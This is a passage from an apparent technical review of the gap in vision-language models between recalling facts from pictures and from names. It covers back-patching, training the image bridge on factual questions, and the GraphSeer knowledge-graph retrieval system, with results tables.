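Venhoff and colleagues used one fixed range of layers for each LLaVA model, and back-patching corrected only 13% of the failures they had selected. Even that figure leaves out any correct answers that back-patching would have spoiled, because the test included only wrong ones. (Their heuristic patching did better, but it needs the backbone's run on the name, so it is a diagnostic tool and not a repair.)

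In both studies that used pictures, back-patching did little for factual questions, although a better choice of layers might improve the result for the LLaVA models.

Back-patching adds no words to the output, but it roughly doubles the computation needed to process the input and requires access to the model's internal vectors. It would be more useful as a guide to new designs. Nikankin and colleagues propose models that can apply more computation to some tokens than to others, which would let image tokens pass through more layers than text tokens.

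### Changing how the model learns

Better training could remove the need for repairs at run time. In the comparison by Venhoff and colleagues, the natively multimodal models and Qwen2.5-VL, which had very extensive multimodal training, lost far less accuracy than the LLaVA models when given a picture instead of a name. They conclude that both kinds of training help, but note that both require orders of magnitude more data and computation than LLaVA's.

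However, this comparison is between finished models that also differ in their language models, vision encoders and data, so it does not show which difference reduces the gap. The category of natively multimodal models is also not clear-cut. Venhoff and colleagues place Gemma-3-12B in it, while Nikankin and colleagues describe the same model as having an adapter design, with a language model trained on pictures from the start. Both descriptions are accurate, because the first concerns the model's training and the second its layout.

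Researchers could test whether more multimodal training closes the gap by varying only the amount of that training and keeping the vision encoder and original language model the same. They could save copies of the model at several points during training and measure the recall gap in each, using entities that all the copies recognise. If more training closes the gap, it should be smaller in later copies.

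Extensive training may also leave more linking failures than the net figures show. Venhoff and colleagues found no loss in Gemma-3-12B, but in the decision-tree study, when shown pictures, the model failed to recall at least 29% of the facts it could recall from names. Ashok and colleagues found large gaps in every model they tested. They conclude that no single training stage introduces the flaw, and that models never fully learn to recall facts from pictures.

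They propose a cheaper remedy for models like LLaVA. Developers usually begin by training the *bridge*, the part that converts the vision encoder's output into image tokens, on pictures with captions. Ashok and colleagues would add factual questions about the entities in the captions. If $v$ is the output of the vision encoder and $B_\phi$ is the bridge with adjustable weights $\phi$, one could write the combined goal as

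$$\max_{\phi} \; \sum \log p\big(\text{caption} \mid B_\phi(v)\big) + \sum \log p\big(\text{answer} \mid B_\phi(v), \text{question}\big)$$

The first sum is the usual training on captions, and the second adds training on questions about facts. Training on captions can reward the bridge for image tokens that lead the model to output "Robin Williams", even if the model identifies him only at layer 20. Training on a question about his spouse rewards the bridge only if the image tokens also help the model retrieve the fact. This could train the bridge to produce image tokens that the early layers can use like a name.

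Ashok and colleagues did not test the proposal. The bridge might memorize the training answers instead of learning a general link to the facts stored in the language model. Researchers could check this by training it on questions about birthplaces and testing it on questions about spouses. The bridge may also be too small to distinguish large numbers of entities, in which case the language model would have to change as well.

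Li and colleagues tried something close to this kind of training, though only as a comparison for their own system. They started from Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B (2026), a model that ranks possible answers instead of writing them. They trained it on photos paired with questions, such as which team a player belongs to, with the correct entity as the target. They then tested it on facts that were not in the training data. The table shows how often the model ranked a correct answer first, before and after training.

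| Collection | Entity in the training data | Entity not in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| YAGO | 4.0 → 15.3% | 7.3 → 8.6% |
| Wikidata | 6.5 → 28.1% | 11.3 → 20.7% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the model mainly learned which answers are common for each kind of question, rather than facts about the pictured entity. For a question about a film's studio, for example, a model could do fairly well by always choosing a large studio. The gain on new Wikidata entities could also mean that the model became better at using facts it had already learned. Testing the trained model with a blank picture would show how well it can answer from the question alone. Any test of the proposal by Ashok and colleagues would need the same control.

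In *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, training for better recognition raised accuracy on factual questions by only about 2 points.

### Supplying facts from outside the model

Li and colleagues take a different approach with GraphSeer. It uses a *knowledge graph*, a database of entities connected by facts, in which each entity also has a name and a photo. Given a photo of the footballer Frank Kooiman and a question about his team, it proceeds as follows:

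1. It compares the photo with those in the graph, using both CLIP and the VLM's internal state when asked for the entity's name. It keeps the three best matches.
2. It adds their names and match scores to the prompt, along with up to 12 facts about the best match, such as "Where was it born? Leiden". It omits facts of the kind that the question asks for, so the model can't copy the answer.
3. The VLM uses the photo, the added text and the question to find the answer.

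Before any special training, adding knowledge graph facts about the matched entity raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-27B (2026) from 6 to 15% on the YAGO questions and from 11 to 22% on the Wikidata questions. Naming the entity in the question, without the added facts, raised accuracy only to 8 and 14%. Most of the benefit of the added facts therefore cannot come from closing the gap between pictures and names.

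Some of the extra benefit probably comes from recognition. The graph search finds the right entity for 61 to 71% of the photos in these two collections, while the model could name only 35% and 47% of the entities. The search has an easier task because it only chooses among several thousand entities with stored photos. The added facts also narrow down the answer. For instance, a footballer born in Leiden is more likely to play for a Dutch club.

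GraphSeer bypasses the gap by giving the model the name and facts as text, so the model doesn't have to connect the photo to what it has stored in its weights. The model's ability to make that connection stays the same, as is clear with entities missing from the graph. In a separate test, Li and colleagues had the untrained Qwen3.5-27B write an answer and matched it to the names in the graph. The table shows how often the correct entity came first, without and then with the added text. The third collection, OVEN, has more varied photos taken in everyday settings.

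| Collection | Entity in the graph | Entity not in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| YAGO | 5.4 → 15.1% | 3.9 → 4.5% |
| Wikidata | 12.3 → 20.3% | 10.0 → 9.7% |
| OVEN | 13.9 → 19.9% | 13.0 → 12.3% |

If an entity is not in the graph, every match is wrong, and the added text makes almost no difference. A method that improved the model's own link between pictures and facts should have helped with these entities too.

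The full GraphSeer system also trains the VLM to judge when to trust a match, and checks the leading candidates against the facts recorded about them. These additions make it more accurate, including on entities missing from the graph, but require more computation. Li and colleagues trained it on eight GPUs, and the full version takes 6.3 seconds per question, although a lighter version takes 1.5 seconds with similar accuracy. A wrong match can still lead to a wrong answer. When the system wrongly matched one film to *True Grit*, it named Jeff Bridges, who appears in *True Grit*, instead of Gene Hackman.
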